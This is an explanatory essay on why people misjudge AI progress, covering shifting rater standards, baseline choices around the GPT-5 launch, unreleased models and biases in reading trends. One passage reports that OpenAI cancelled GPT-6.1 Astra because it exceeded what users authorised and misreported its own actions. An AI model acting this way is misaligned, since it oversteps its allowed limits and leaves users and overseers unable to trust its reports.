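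Another test found that the models' scores drifted together. Of 18 frozen models with many votes, 17 had a significant rise in rejections. For each model, the researchers used pairs that did not include it to estimate how much harsher voters had become each month, then subtracted this from the model's own results. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19, which is strong evidence against the idea that companies had secretly made individual models worse. The test doesn't rule out harder prompts as a cause, since they would affect all the models at once.

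Websites and developers can use the same method to tell whether a product is getting worse or people's standards are rising. They keep a few frozen models in the comparison and check whether the new model's ratings fall more than theirs. One person can do something similar by saving old answers and comparing them with new ones without knowing which is which.

The data end in August 2024, so this study can't show whether standards have kept rising. The site has now collected more than 5.5 million votes on text answers, according to AI Engineer (2026). Later votes are not directly comparable because a new version of the site lets people ask follow-up questions after voting and shows the winning answer to the next two models, according to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. Visitors to the site also chose to spend time comparing chatbots, and people who use AI less may have raised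 their standards more slowly.

### A reference point that moves

Psychologists described rising standards long before chatbots. In *Adaptation-Level Theory* (1964), Harry Helson argued that people judge things against a reference point, the "adaptation level", that combines their past experiences. A room at 15°C feels warm to someone who has come in from the snow and cold to someone who has just left a sauna.

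For AI, this could work like a running average. Suppose someone has read 100 chatbot answers with an average quality of 5 out of 10, and judges each new answer against the average so far. An answer of quality 6 seems good. A single 9 raises the average only to 5.04, so the next 6 still seems good. But if the next 100 answers have an average quality of 8, the running average rises to about 6.5, and a 6 seems poor.

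One Arena result fits this account. Voters were no harsher right after seeing a strong model, as one would expect if each answer moves the reference point only slightly. The arrival of new leading models had no consistent effect. Rejections of frozen pairs rose by about 5 points when GPT-4o joined the site in May 2024, but fell by about 1 point when GPT-4 Turbo's April version joined.

Chen and colleagues cannot show that better AI caused the harsher votes. They don't know which other chatbots the voters had used. The average quality of the models on the site also rose almost in a straight line, so anything else that grew steadily over those months, such as public irritation with AI, would fit the data equally well. They propose an experiment in which some people use a stronger AI and others a weaker one, and everyone then rates the same saved answers.

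### Blue dots that became rare

Experiments on simpler judgments show that standards can change within an hour or so, even when people try to keep them fixed. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time for half a second each. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue, and the students said whether each one was blue.

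For some students, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the others, the share was 50% for the first 200 dots, then fell in steps to 40%, 28%, 16% and 6%, where it stayed from dot 351 to the end. The first group judged each shade the same way at the end as at the beginning. As blue dots became rare, the second group began to call some in-between dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

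Warning students that blue dots would become less common did not prevent the shift, and neither did reducing the share of blue dots suddenly. In another version, the researchers asked some students to be consistent and offered $10 to the five most consistent. The money reduced the shift but did not eliminate it. People's judgments shifted in a similar way when they decided whether computer-generated faces were threatening and whether proposed experiments were unethical.

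If the same thing happens with chatbots, people will widen their idea of a bad answer as bad answers become rarer. In 2023, a user might have called an answer bad only if it contained invented facts. By 2026, with fewer invented facts, the same user might call an answer bad because its introduction is dull. The user could then call about as many answers bad as before, even though the answers had improved.

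The effect also works in reverse. When Levari and colleagues raised the share of blue dots from 6% to 50%, students called fewer of the in-between dots blue. People who use a service that really is getting worse might therefore become more tolerant of its mistakes and underestimate the decline.

### When people narrow the category instead

In some experiments, people do the opposite and overlook rare things. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes studies in which people search for targets such as weapons in X-ray images of luggage. When weapons are rare, people can miss 30–40% of them, compared with about 10% when they are common.

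The difference seems to depend largely on whether people learn which of their answers are right. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) repeated the dot experiment with 51 people in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*. Each person judged 600 dots with feedback and 600 without, and in both sets the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10% after the first 200. People then called more of the ambiguous dots blue when they had no feedback, as in the original experiment, but fewer when they got feedback after every dot.

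The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice that they keep saying "not blue" and start saying "blue" more often to compensate. People with feedback learn that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, so they say "blue" less often.

People who already know how rare something is can also become more reluctant to report it, even without feedback. This may be why doctors overlook rare diseases in images.

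Widening a category is the less reliable of the two effects, especially outside the simplest laboratory tasks. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals to spot abnormal blood cells. When abnormal cells became rarer, both groups reported fewer of them if they received feedback. Without feedback, neither group changed its standard significantly. In *'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness*, Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024) found that the category widened when 138 students judged which behaviours were signs of mental illness. The effect was small, and the study had only about a 65% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

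Albrecht and Spektor's *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* describes work that found the effect in judgments of women's body size but not men's. It also cites a 2022 study by Levari, in which the effect shrank or vanished when the rare category came to include more extreme examples. When blue dots become rare, an in-between dot becomes one of the bluest that people see, and adding bluer dots offsets this. The result suggests that people judge an item partly by comparing it with the others they see.

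Chatbot users usually get little feedback on their judgments, which puts them closer to the conditions in which people widen categories. Nobody tells them whether an essay they called bad was bad, and there is no agreed standard to check it against. Programmers get feedback because their code runs or crashes. If feedback keeps standards stable for AI as well, people's judgments of AI-written code should drift less than their judgments of prose. This prediction comes from experiments with dots and blood cells, and the Arena study did not test it.

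### The "AI effect"

AI researchers have long complained about another moving standard, which they call the AI effect. Once a machine can do something, people stop counting it as a sign of intelligence. Pamela McCorduck described the pattern in her 1979 history of the field, *Machines Who Think*. That same year, Douglas Hofstadter credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the remark that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. The usual example is chess, which many people thought required real intelligence to play well. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, critics described its method as mere calculation.

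People who stop counting a task as requiring intelligence once AI can do it will always think AI has made no progress towards intelligence, because the only tasks they still count are ones AI can't do.

It is sometimes reasonable to stop counting a task as evidence of general ability. Deep Blue examined enormous numbers of positions and could do nothing except play chess, so its victory showed that chess requires less general ability than many people had assumed. Arena voters who became harsher had a different reason. If Chen and colleagues are right, these voters judged the same answers more harshly because they had learned that better ones were possible.

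There is much less evidence for the AI effect than for rising standards on Chatbot Arena. Most of it consists of remarks by people who work in AI and feel that others undervalue their achievements. People who went on calling chess programs intelligent had no reason to complain, so their views were recorded less often. In their 2023 paper *The AI Effect*, Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin reported that people who had learned about advances in AI rated distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human. This supports the effect only indirectly, because it concerns what people think makes humans special. A direct test would ask people whether a task requires intelligence before a machine can do it, then ask them again once one can.

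## Comparing a release with the wrong baseline

Even people whose standards never change can misjudge progress if they compare a new model with the wrong baseline. Someone who tries every release compares the new model with one from a few weeks earlier, while someone who last used a chatbot two years ago compares it with the one they used then. Both may describe the difference they see accurately and still disagree about whether AI is improving, because neither has accounted for the time between the models they compared.

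### Improvement per release and per year

People often judge AI progress by how much each release improves, but whether AI has stalled depends on how much it improves over a given time. The two measures diverge when companies start to release models more often. Suppose the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises by 15 points a year, roughly its rate since April 2024. The more often somebody sets a new record, the smaller the average step between records.

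| Time between records | Average gain per record |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 15 points |
| 6 months | 7.5 points |
| 3 months | 3.8 points |
| 7 weeks | 2 points |

GPT-4 held the top score on the index for about a year, but according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), no later model has held it for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024 and the median leader kept it for about seven weeks.

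A person who switches to each new leading model therefore gains about 2 points each time and may not notice any of the changes, while a person who switches once a year gains the year's full 15 points at once.

Measuring progress per release can also hide a slowdown. If each new leading model is still 2 points better than the last, but the time between leading models grows from 7 weeks to 14, the yearly rate of improvement has halved.

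Model names add to the confusion because developers choose which model gets a new number. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, a newsletter article written soon after the GPT-5 launch, argues that OpenAI could have given the name GPT-5 to o3, a reasoning model it announced in December 2024. The version of o3 that OpenAI later released scores almost 18 ECI points more than the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. If o3 had been called GPT-5, it would have looked like a new generation, and the model released in August 2025 would have looked like a minor update.

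### The GPT-5 launch

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after what Fast Company (2025) called weeks of hype. Sam Altman had said the model scared him and that using it was like having a PhD advisor on any topic.

The launch of GPT-5 went badly. OpenAI withdrew its older models without warning, then quickly reversed the decision. There were technical faults in the first days, and users couldn't tell which model was answering them. More than 4,000 people signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o. These complaints were mostly about how OpenAI ran the product, so they are weak evidence about GPT-5's capabilities.

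Many journalists saw a wider problem. *New Scientist* wrote that GPT-5's "modest gains" suggested AI progress was slowing down, and the *Financial Times* asked whether AI was "hitting a wall". Wilkins went further in *Scientists Are Getting Seriously Worried That We've Already Hit Peak AI*, writing that "the tech really isn't getting better". But Wilkins also acknowledged that GPT-5 did better on benchmarks and argued that the gains were shrinking, which would be a slowdown rather than a stall.

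Epoch AI's scores show how much a release's apparent progress depends on the baseline. The table compares GPT-5, which scored 150.0, with five models that each had the highest score when they came out.

| Earlier record holder | Release date | ECI | GPT-5's lead | Lead divided by years between releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 148.0 | 2.0 | 12 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 2.9 | 9 |
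| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 7.3 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.0 | 20.0 | 18 |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 125.8 | 24.2 | 10 |

GPT-5's lead ranges from 2.0 to 24.2 points depending on which earlier model it is compared with, but the yearly rate of improvement only ranges from about 9 to 18 points. At 15 points a year, the expected gain in the eight weeks between o3-pro and GPT-5 is about 2.4 points, so the actual gain of 2.0 was close to normal. The rate since GPT-4 is lower partly because the top score barely rose in the year after GPT-4's release.

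Four of the five rates are below 15, so there may have been a mild slowdown in 2025, but none is close to zero. The comparison with o3-pro is the least informative because Epoch AI's 90% intervals for the two models overlap almost completely (147.3 to 156.3 for GPT-5 and 145.4 to 155.2 for o3-pro).

The ECI formula also helps explain why people who had kept up with new models were disappointed. On WeirdML, the machine-learning benchmark that Epoch AI uses as an illustration, the formula implies expected scores of about 17% for GPT-4, 55% for o3-pro and 59% for GPT-5. Someone moving to GPT-5 from o3-pro would therefore see about 4 more successes in every 100 tasks, compared with about 42 more for someone moving from GPT-4.

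Some critics did compare GPT-5 with GPT-4, but thought the improvement was smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. When Obsolete asked the *New Scientist* reporter for examples, he gave two benchmarks. On HumanEval, a coding test, GPT-3 solved nothing, GPT-4 solved 67% and GPT-5 solved 93.4%. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44%, GPT-4 scored 86% and GPT-5 scored only a few points higher. After GPT-4, only 33 points remained to be gained on HumanEval and 14 on MMLU, so no later model could have repeated the earlier jumps of 67 and 42 points.

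METR's time horizon has no such maximum. By Epoch AI's calculation, GPT-4's 50% horizon was 36 times as long as GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times as long as GPT-4's. This makes GPT-5 the smaller step, but it also took less time:

- GPT-3 to GPT-4: a 36-fold rise is 5.2 doublings in 34 months, or one every 6.6 months.
- GPT-4 to GPT-5: a 25-fold rise is 4.6 doublings in 29 months, or one every 6.2 months.

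These rates are practically the same. The estimate for GPT-3 is rough, since METR put its horizon at only nine seconds.

### What the critics got right

The critics were right that GPT-5 fell short of expectations. As Newport wrote, many people had hoped for a leap like those to GPT-3 and GPT-4, and OpenAI had encouraged that hope. But progress can be slower than forecast without having stopped. People who expected GPT-5 to repeat the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 were expecting 34 months of improvement from a model released eight weeks after the previous record holder.

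Newport also gave a reason to expect smaller gains. The leaps to GPT-3 and GPT-4 had come from pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Companies had trained larger models on more text. After GPT-4, he reported, continuing to do this produced smaller improvements, so companies turned to post-training, which refines a pretrained model for particular kinds of work. He compared pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up. On this view, post-training would keep improving benchmark scores without making models much more useful.

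Marcus made a similar complaint about usefulness, telling Newport that he didn't hear many companies saying 2025's models were much more useful to them than 2024's. But Altman told journalists that business demand for OpenAI's models had doubled after the launch. Neither statement measures usefulness, and Altman had an obvious interest in reporting strong demand.

Later evidence partly supports Newport's account of pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 18 times as much computing power to train GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as it used for GPT-4. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 on ECI, 12 points more than GPT-4 but 5 points less than o1, a reasoning model released two months earlier.

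In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published internal measurements of pretraining in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). They use log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text or code in material it has not seen, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi, who writes the newsletter thezvi, pointed out that GPT-5.2 scored only slightly better than GPT-4, although it came out almost three years later. He concluded that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years had come from post-training and reasoning.

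If so, Newport was right that OpenAI's pretraining gains had faded, but the best models kept improving by other means. Pretraining then improved again. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's log-perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

This acceleration is less certain than the ECI trend. Zvi reports that OpenAI used little test data, and that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* explains that the measure also misses improvements from reasoning, so a flat line would not show that the models had stopped improving.

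The launch influenced opinion in Washington too. Two days later, David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI czar, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chips to China soon afterwards. Obsolete attributes the decision to the belief that AI had stalled, but the order of events is weak evidence for that.

### Taking one company for the frontier

Someone who follows a single developer can mistake a pause in its progress for a halt in AI as a whole. In November 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.1, which scored 149.8 on ECI, no better than GPT-5 had three months earlier. Five days after GPT-5.1, Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.4. A ChatGPT user would have seen no progress since August, while the frontier had risen by more than 3 points.

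The gap can be much wider when one company falls behind. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, scored 4 points higher than the largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024. Over the same period, the record rose by 15 points, from 130.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 144.9 for an early Gemini 2.5 Pro. People who ran only Meta's models had good evidence that Meta was improving slowly, but not that AI as a whole was improving slowly.

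Releases from a company that is catching up create the opposite impression. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.6 in November 2025, 5 points more than Opus 4.1 had in August. Anthropic's customers saw a clear improvement, but Opus 4.5 did not advance the frontier, because Gemini 3 Pro had scored higher six days earlier.

### Judging the frontier from a free or older model

Many people judge AI by their chatbot's default model. In ChatGPT, that was GPT-4o for most of the year before GPT-5. OpenAI's reasoning models were much more capable, but users had to pick them from a menu.

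Three days after the GPT-5 launch, Altman said the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from less than 1% to 7%. Among subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, which cost $20 a month, it had risen from 7% to 24%. Willison (2025) saw the figures as a sign of how rarely people had switched away from GPT-4o. Because these are daily figures, someone who used a reasoning model every few weeks would be missing from most days' counts, so the share of free users who had tried one before the launch could have been higher than 1%.

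The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 129.3 on ECI, nearly 19 points below o3-pro. At 15 points a year, that gap is about 15 months of progress. A free user who complained in July 2025 that ChatGPT had hardly improved since the previous summer might have been right about the default model and wrong about the frontier.

Use of reasoning rose without any effort from users because GPT-5 could turn it on automatically. But on a given day, 93% of free users and 76% of Plus subscribers didn't use it. They were judging GPT-5 by its quicker answers, while its ECI score reflects its best performance.

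In 2026, the default model is still not the most capable one. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that on 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for professional work and for use in other companies' products. Six days later, the company began offering ChatGPT users a version of Sol for everyday conversation. People who judge OpenAI's progress from those conversations are testing Sol, not Astra, the company's flagship line.

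A fair comparison of the frontier uses the best model available on each date, with enough reasoning time. Someone who can afford only free models can compare this year's with last year's. That comparison measures how fast free AI is improving, which may be what matters to them, but that rate can differ from the rate at the frontier.

### Models the public cannot use

The frontier includes models that only their developers can use. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, it already had a far more capable model, which it released the following March as GPT-4. According to Obsolete, the gap between finishing a model and releasing it then shrank as competitors hurried to keep up.

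A constant delay does not change the apparent rate of progress. If companies always release models six months after finishing them, the models the public sees are six months behind but improve just as fast. The apparent rate is wrong only while the delay is changing. Suppose the delay grows from three months to nine over a year. The public then sees six months of progress in twelve, or 7.5 ECI points instead of 15. If the delay instead shrinks from nine months to three, the public sees 18 months of progress in a year, and AI seems to speed up.

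In 2026, safety concerns gave companies new reasons to delay releases. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, a month after GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected it to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, OpenAI said it cancelled the model because it did not reliably stay within what users had authorised or tell them accurately what it had done.

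Someone who checked in late October would have found the same flagship OpenAI model as in September, even though the company had trained a newer one. OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. At the usual rate of progress, about ten weeks without a new flagship would hide a gain of about 3 points.

In September, OpenAI also stopped training its most capable models and strengthened its security after a configuration error gave a research model limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates the announcement to 23 October, so for three weeks outsiders could have believed training was still paused.

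A company that withholds a finished model hides progress it has already made. Pausing training does delay progress, but at 15 points a year, an eleven-day pause delays less than half a point. If every leading company paused for a year, progress could really stall, but the stall would result from their decision and would not be evidence that AI had reached a ceiling.

The clearest public signs of stronger unreleased models come from mathematics. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years, with help from an unreleased version of Claude. According to Exame, the communities behind the Lean language and its mathematical library said they had verified the proof. Lean lets a computer check every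 step of a proof.

Mills also reports that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of mathematical results. Pachocki says OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for over a year, and that the breakthroughs began after an upgrade to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76.

A computer-checked proof is good evidence because people can accept it without trusting Anthropic. But it shows only that a person and a model together solved one problem, not how much of the work the model did, how many other problems it failed to solve, or whether it would write a contract better than public models.

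### How much hidden models can explain

A flat stretch of releases is weaker evidence of a stall if companies may be withholding their best models, because withholding could also produce a flat stretch. How much weaker depends on how likely companies are to be doing this. To use invented numbers, suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AI has stalled, and the top public score then stays flat for six months. If AI has stalled, the chance of such a flat stretch is 95%. If it hasn't, the chance is 10% when companies release their best models and 90% when they withhold them.

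| Chance that companies are withholding their best models | Chance of a flat stretch if progress continues | Likelihood ratio for a stall | Belief in a stall afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 9.5 | 70% |
| 25% | 30% | 3.2 | 44% |
| 50% | 50% | 1.9 | 32% |

Belief in a stall rises in every row. Even if companies were certainly withholding their best models, the ratio would be about 1.06, and belief would stay near 20%. In this example, secrecy can make a flat stretch nearly useless as evidence of a stall, but it cannot make it evidence of progress.

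Outsiders need separate evidence before they assume that unreleased models are improving. If they count rising scores as progress and assume that flat scores mean companies are keeping better models secret, no score could change their minds.

Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. These claims are some evidence, and many of the sources were warning about danger, not promoting a product. But the sources were anonymous, and Mills gives no scores for comparing the hidden models with public ones. Companies that sell AI or want investors also have a reason to let people believe they have something better in reserve. Nobody outside OpenAI can check how much better GPT-6.1 Astra was than its predecessor, or whether it was better overall.

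Published measurements are more useful. OpenAI's log-perplexity chart includes an unreleased model, which Zvi describes as a further advance on GPT-6.2. Cotra and Denain left that model out when they estimated the recent acceleration.

Later releases can also help test claims that companies have made progress they haven't released. If companies keep improving their models by 15 points a year but release nothing better for six months, the next model to reflect all of that work should beat the old record by about 7 or 8 points. A gain of only 1 or 2 would suggest that the companies had made little progress or were still holding back their best models. Independent tests of the unreleased models could show which explanation was right.

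## How people judge a trend from a few points

Even with a fair baseline, people still have to judge the direction of progress from a few scores. Psychologists have studied such judgments for more than fifty years and found that people trust small samples too much, underestimate exponential growth, forecast less change than the data show, and pay too little attention to how reliable a signal is.

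The classic experiments used statistics problems, pollution figures, sales charts and coloured balls, so their results apply to AI progress only by analogy. Surveys of people's forecasts of AI progress are more direct evidence, but they measure how wrong the forecasts were and only sometimes show why.

### The law of small numbers

In *Belief in the law of small numbers* (1971), Tversky and Kahneman reported asking professional psychologists a question about repeating an experiment. An experiment on 20 people gave a statistically significant result (z = 2.23, where the usual threshold is 1.96). If it is repeated on 10 new people, what is the chance that their result will also be significant on a one-tailed test?

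Psychologists were asked how likely a significant result was to be significant again in a new sample half the size, and their median answer was about 85%. If the true effect is as large as the first experiment suggested, the correct answer is just under 50%, because halving the sample divides the expected z by √2, which gives 1.58, and the threshold for a one-tailed test is 1.645. The psychologists had expected a small sample to resemble the whole population closely, which only large samples reliably do.

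The original article is weak evidence by modern standards. Peer Community In, which reviews research plans, called the article "shockingly sparse" on methods when recommending a plan to replicate it. More recent experiments support the idea. Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017), in *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, paid people for accurate answers about coin flips. Participants overestimated the chance that a short sequence would be balanced between heads and tails. Six flips produce exactly three heads only 31% of the time. For large samples, participants underestimated how close the share of heads would come to half.

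People who judge AI releases in the same way will wrongly expect every two or three releases to show the average rate of progress, so when a few releases don't, they will think the trend has changed. They will also give too little weight to a long record of scores, which is much better evidence.

People also tend to be too sure of their forecasts when data are noisy. In *Factors affecting judgmental forecasts and confidence intervals* (Lawrence and Makridakis, 1989), 350 MBA students made forecasts from 18 data series and gave a range for each forecast. The students adjusted their ranges too little for the randomness in the series, compared with a standard statistical method.

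### Exponential growth bias

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each period. People tend to extend such a series as if it gained about the same amount each time. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria demonstrated this in 1975 with tasks such as one in which a pollution index rose from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years, and people estimated its value five years later. At that rate the index would reach about 22,000, while adding the last year's gain five times gives 613. In such tasks, it was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct answer.

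Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman (2009) found a related error in household finance. They used surveys that asked Americans how much they would expect to repay over a year on $1,000 of furniture, and what interest rate that implied. Someone who expects to repay $1,200 in monthly instalments might say 20%, but the true rate is about 35% because the debt shrinks every month. Households that made larger errors borrowed more and saved less, though this correlation does not prove that the error caused the borrowing.

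Joris Lammers and colleagues (2020) ran three studies in the United States during the first wave of Covid-19, which Schrittwieser compared with AI progress. People perceived the growth in cases as more linear than it was. Telling them how to avoid this mistake raised their estimates of growth and their support for social distancing. Wagenaar and Sagaria had found that explaining exponential growth did not help, so researchers disagree about how easily people can correct the bias.

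The bias matters when people extrapolate METR's time horizon, which has grown roughly exponentially. Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour, up from half an hour four months earlier. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will reach a 40-hour working week in about 21 months. If it instead gains half an hour every four months, reaching that length will take 26 years. Someone who assumes linear growth could sincerely conclude that AI will not do a week's work during their career.

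The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), by contrast, has risen in roughly a straight line since 2024, so people who extend it by eye have no exponential to misjudge. Exponential growth bias also does not explain why anyone would think progress had stopped, because a person who expects straight-line growth and gets exponential growth should be surprised by how much better each model is. The bias better explains why people think AI will never be able to do something.

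### Trend damping

People's forecasts often lie below a rising trend and above a falling one, which psychologists call trend damping. The usual explanation was that people start from the last point they saw and adjust too little. *Trend Damping* (Harvey and Reimers, 2013) tested this explanation in three experiments.

Participants played advisers to a company. They saw a graph of its sales over 50 periods and marked their forecasts for the next eight. In the first experiment, the researchers analysed results from 662 people, who each saw 20 graphs. When sales were rising ever faster, people generally forecast too little growth. When sales were levelling off sharply, they forecast too much growth, which Harvey and Reimers call anti-damping. Insufficient adjustment can't explain anti-damping, because these people had adjusted too far. Random noise in the graphs made both errors larger.

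The second experiment used straight lines and offered rewards for accuracy. People again forecast too little growth for steep lines and too much for shallow ones. They also gave higher forecasts for the same line if the other graphs they saw were steeper.

That meant people might only have been averaging the graphs in the experiment, so each person in the third experiment saw a single graph. People still showed damping for straight and accelerating series, and weaker anti-damping for decelerating ones. Harvey and Reimers analysed data from 965 people after excluding about a quarter of the original sample for extreme forecasts.

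Researchers conclude that people judge each graph by how fast they have learned to expect things to grow outside the laboratory. Growth often starts fast and then levels off as resources run out, as it does in animal populations, tumours and the spread of new technologies. The trend always continued in the experiments, so expecting it to flatten was an error there, but with real data it often isn't. Researchers who compared statistical forecasts for 1,001 real series, and later for 3,003, found that long-range forecasts were more accurate when they damped the trend, meaning that they assumed it would gradually flatten.

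A simple way to damp a forecast is to multiply each period's expected gain by a number φ between 0 and 1:

forecast = latest value + gain per period × (φ + φ² + φ³ + …)

If φ is 0.8 and a score has been rising by 15 points a year, the expected gains over the next three years are 12, 9.6 and 7.7 points. That is about 29 points in total, compared with 45 if the score kept rising by 15 points a year.

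Whether it makes sense to damp a trend in AI depends on the measure. Scores on a benchmark with a maximum of 100% have to level off eventually, so forecasters should damp the trend at some point. ECI and the time horizon have no maximum. People who damped those trends in early 2025 would have forecast too little growth, because ECI kept rising at about the same rate and the time horizon began doubling about every four months instead of every seven. They may still be right over a longer period, since experts disagree about whether AI progress will follow an S-shaped curve.

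Experience also seems to affect how much people damp a trend. Harvey and Reimers describe a 1983 study by Gideon Keren in which people in Canada and Israel saw four years of exponentially rising food prices and forecast later prices. Both groups forecast too little growth, but the Israelis, who had lived through much higher inflation, underestimated it far less. This is a guess, but people who work with every new AI model might similarly damp the trend in AI progress less than people who rarely use one. Their forecasts would be more accurate only while the growth continued.

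Damping alone leads people to forecast slower progress, not a stall. Anti-damping might contribute more to claims of a stall. Someone who uses AI only for simple tasks sees very gradual improvement. If they expect that improvement to speed up to a more normal rate, the next release will disappoint them even if it continues the trend exactly. Harvey and Reimers did not study disappointment, so this too is speculation.

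### System neglect

A person watching AI releases has to decide whether a poor one is a sign of change or just noise. Massey and Wu (2005) studied this kind of decision in *Detecting Regime Shifts*. They begin with two business examples, which they advise readers to interpret with caution. In the late 1980s, Xerox saw Japanese chipmakers moving to X-ray-based manufacturing and shifted resources to follow, but the industry never made the change. In the late 1970s, the bicycle maker Schwinn dismissed mountain bikes as a fad and lost its lead in the American market.

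Massey and Wu built on earlier work by Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky, who distinguished the strength of evidence from its weight. Suppose a coin is biased 70% towards either heads or tails. Getting 32 heads in 60 flips is better evidence that it favours heads than getting four in five, although four in five looks more convincing because the proportion is more extreme. The likelihood ratio depends on the difference between the number of heads and tails, which is four in the long run and three in the short one, giving ratios of about 30 and 13.

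Massey and Wu's hypothesis is that people react mainly to the signal in front of them and too little to the system that produced it. They call this system neglect. Their experiments worked as follows:

1. A computer draws balls from a bin that contains mostly red balls.
2. Before each draw, it may switch permanently to a bin that contains mostly blue balls. Participants know the chance of a switch, q.
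3. Participants also know what is in the bins. With a 60/40 mix, the colour of a ball is a noisy signal. With a 90/10 mix, it is a precise one.
4. After each ball, participants judge whether the computer has switched.

The correct answer follows from Bayes' rule. If the odds of a switch before a draw are known, the odds after it are:

new odds = (old odds + q) / (1 − q) × likelihood ratio

For a blue ball, the likelihood ratio is 60/40 = 1.5 with noisy bins and 90/10 = 9 with precise ones. The table gives the correct probability of a switch when the first balls drawn are all blue.

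| Bins | Chance of a switch before each draw | After 1 blue ball | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy (60/40) | 2.5% (stable) | 4% | 9% | 16% |
| Noisy (60/40) | 20% (unstable) | 27% | 52% | 71% |
| Precise (90/10) | 2.5% (stable) | 19% | 70% | 96% |
| Precise (90/10) | 20% (unstable) | 69% | 96% | over 99% |

Someone who sees the same blue ball should be 4% sure of a switch in one setting and 69% sure in another. A person who reacts to the ball but neglects the setting will give answers that are too similar across settings. They will tend to be too high in stable, noisy settings and too low in unstable, precise ones.

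In the first study, 40 people gave probabilities. After a blue ball in the most stable and noisy setting, they should typically have raised their estimate by about 6 points, but they raised it by 2. In the most unstable and precise setting, they should have raised it by 23 points, but they raised it by 12. Their answers varied too little between settings, as Massey and Wu had predicted. But people underreacted in 11 of the 12 settings, including the most stable and noisy one. The hypothesis predicts only where people will overreact more or less, not that they will overreact at all.

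Massey and Wu ruled out random mistakes as the cause of the pattern in a second study, with 32 people. They chose sequences for which the correct answers were close to 50% in every setting, so errors could go either way, and found the same pattern.

In the third study, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball and earned 9 cents for each correct prediction. They should have started predicting blue once a switch was more likely than not. In the most stable and noisy setting, they did so when the evidence justified, on average, only an 11% chance of a switch, roughly what two blue balls at the start would justify. In the most unstable and precise setting, they waited until the chance was 90%. Overall, they changed their predictions 42% more often than they should have.

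Massey and Wu suggest that having to choose red or blue encourages people to react to noise, while giving a probability lets them make small adjustments. *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change* reports that their model also gave a good description of how 30 people over- and underreacted in a later experiment.

### A steady but noisy series of releases

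The red bin in the experiment corresponds to continued progress, the blue bin to a stall, and a blue ball to a release that seems no better than the last. For most users, this signal is even noisier than a draw from a 60/40 bin, since testing ten everyday prompts gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1, as in the earlier example.

The chance of a stall is harder to estimate, since nobody tells the public what it is. Suppose it is 2.5% before each release and a leading model comes out every seven weeks. The chance that a stall begins within a year is then about 17%.

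| Disappointing releases in a row | Probability of a stall |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 6% |
| 3 | 9% |
| 4 | 12% |
| 5 | 15% |

Someone who had tried none of the five models should already have put the chance of a stall at 12%, so the disappointing releases raise it by only three percentage points, to 15%.

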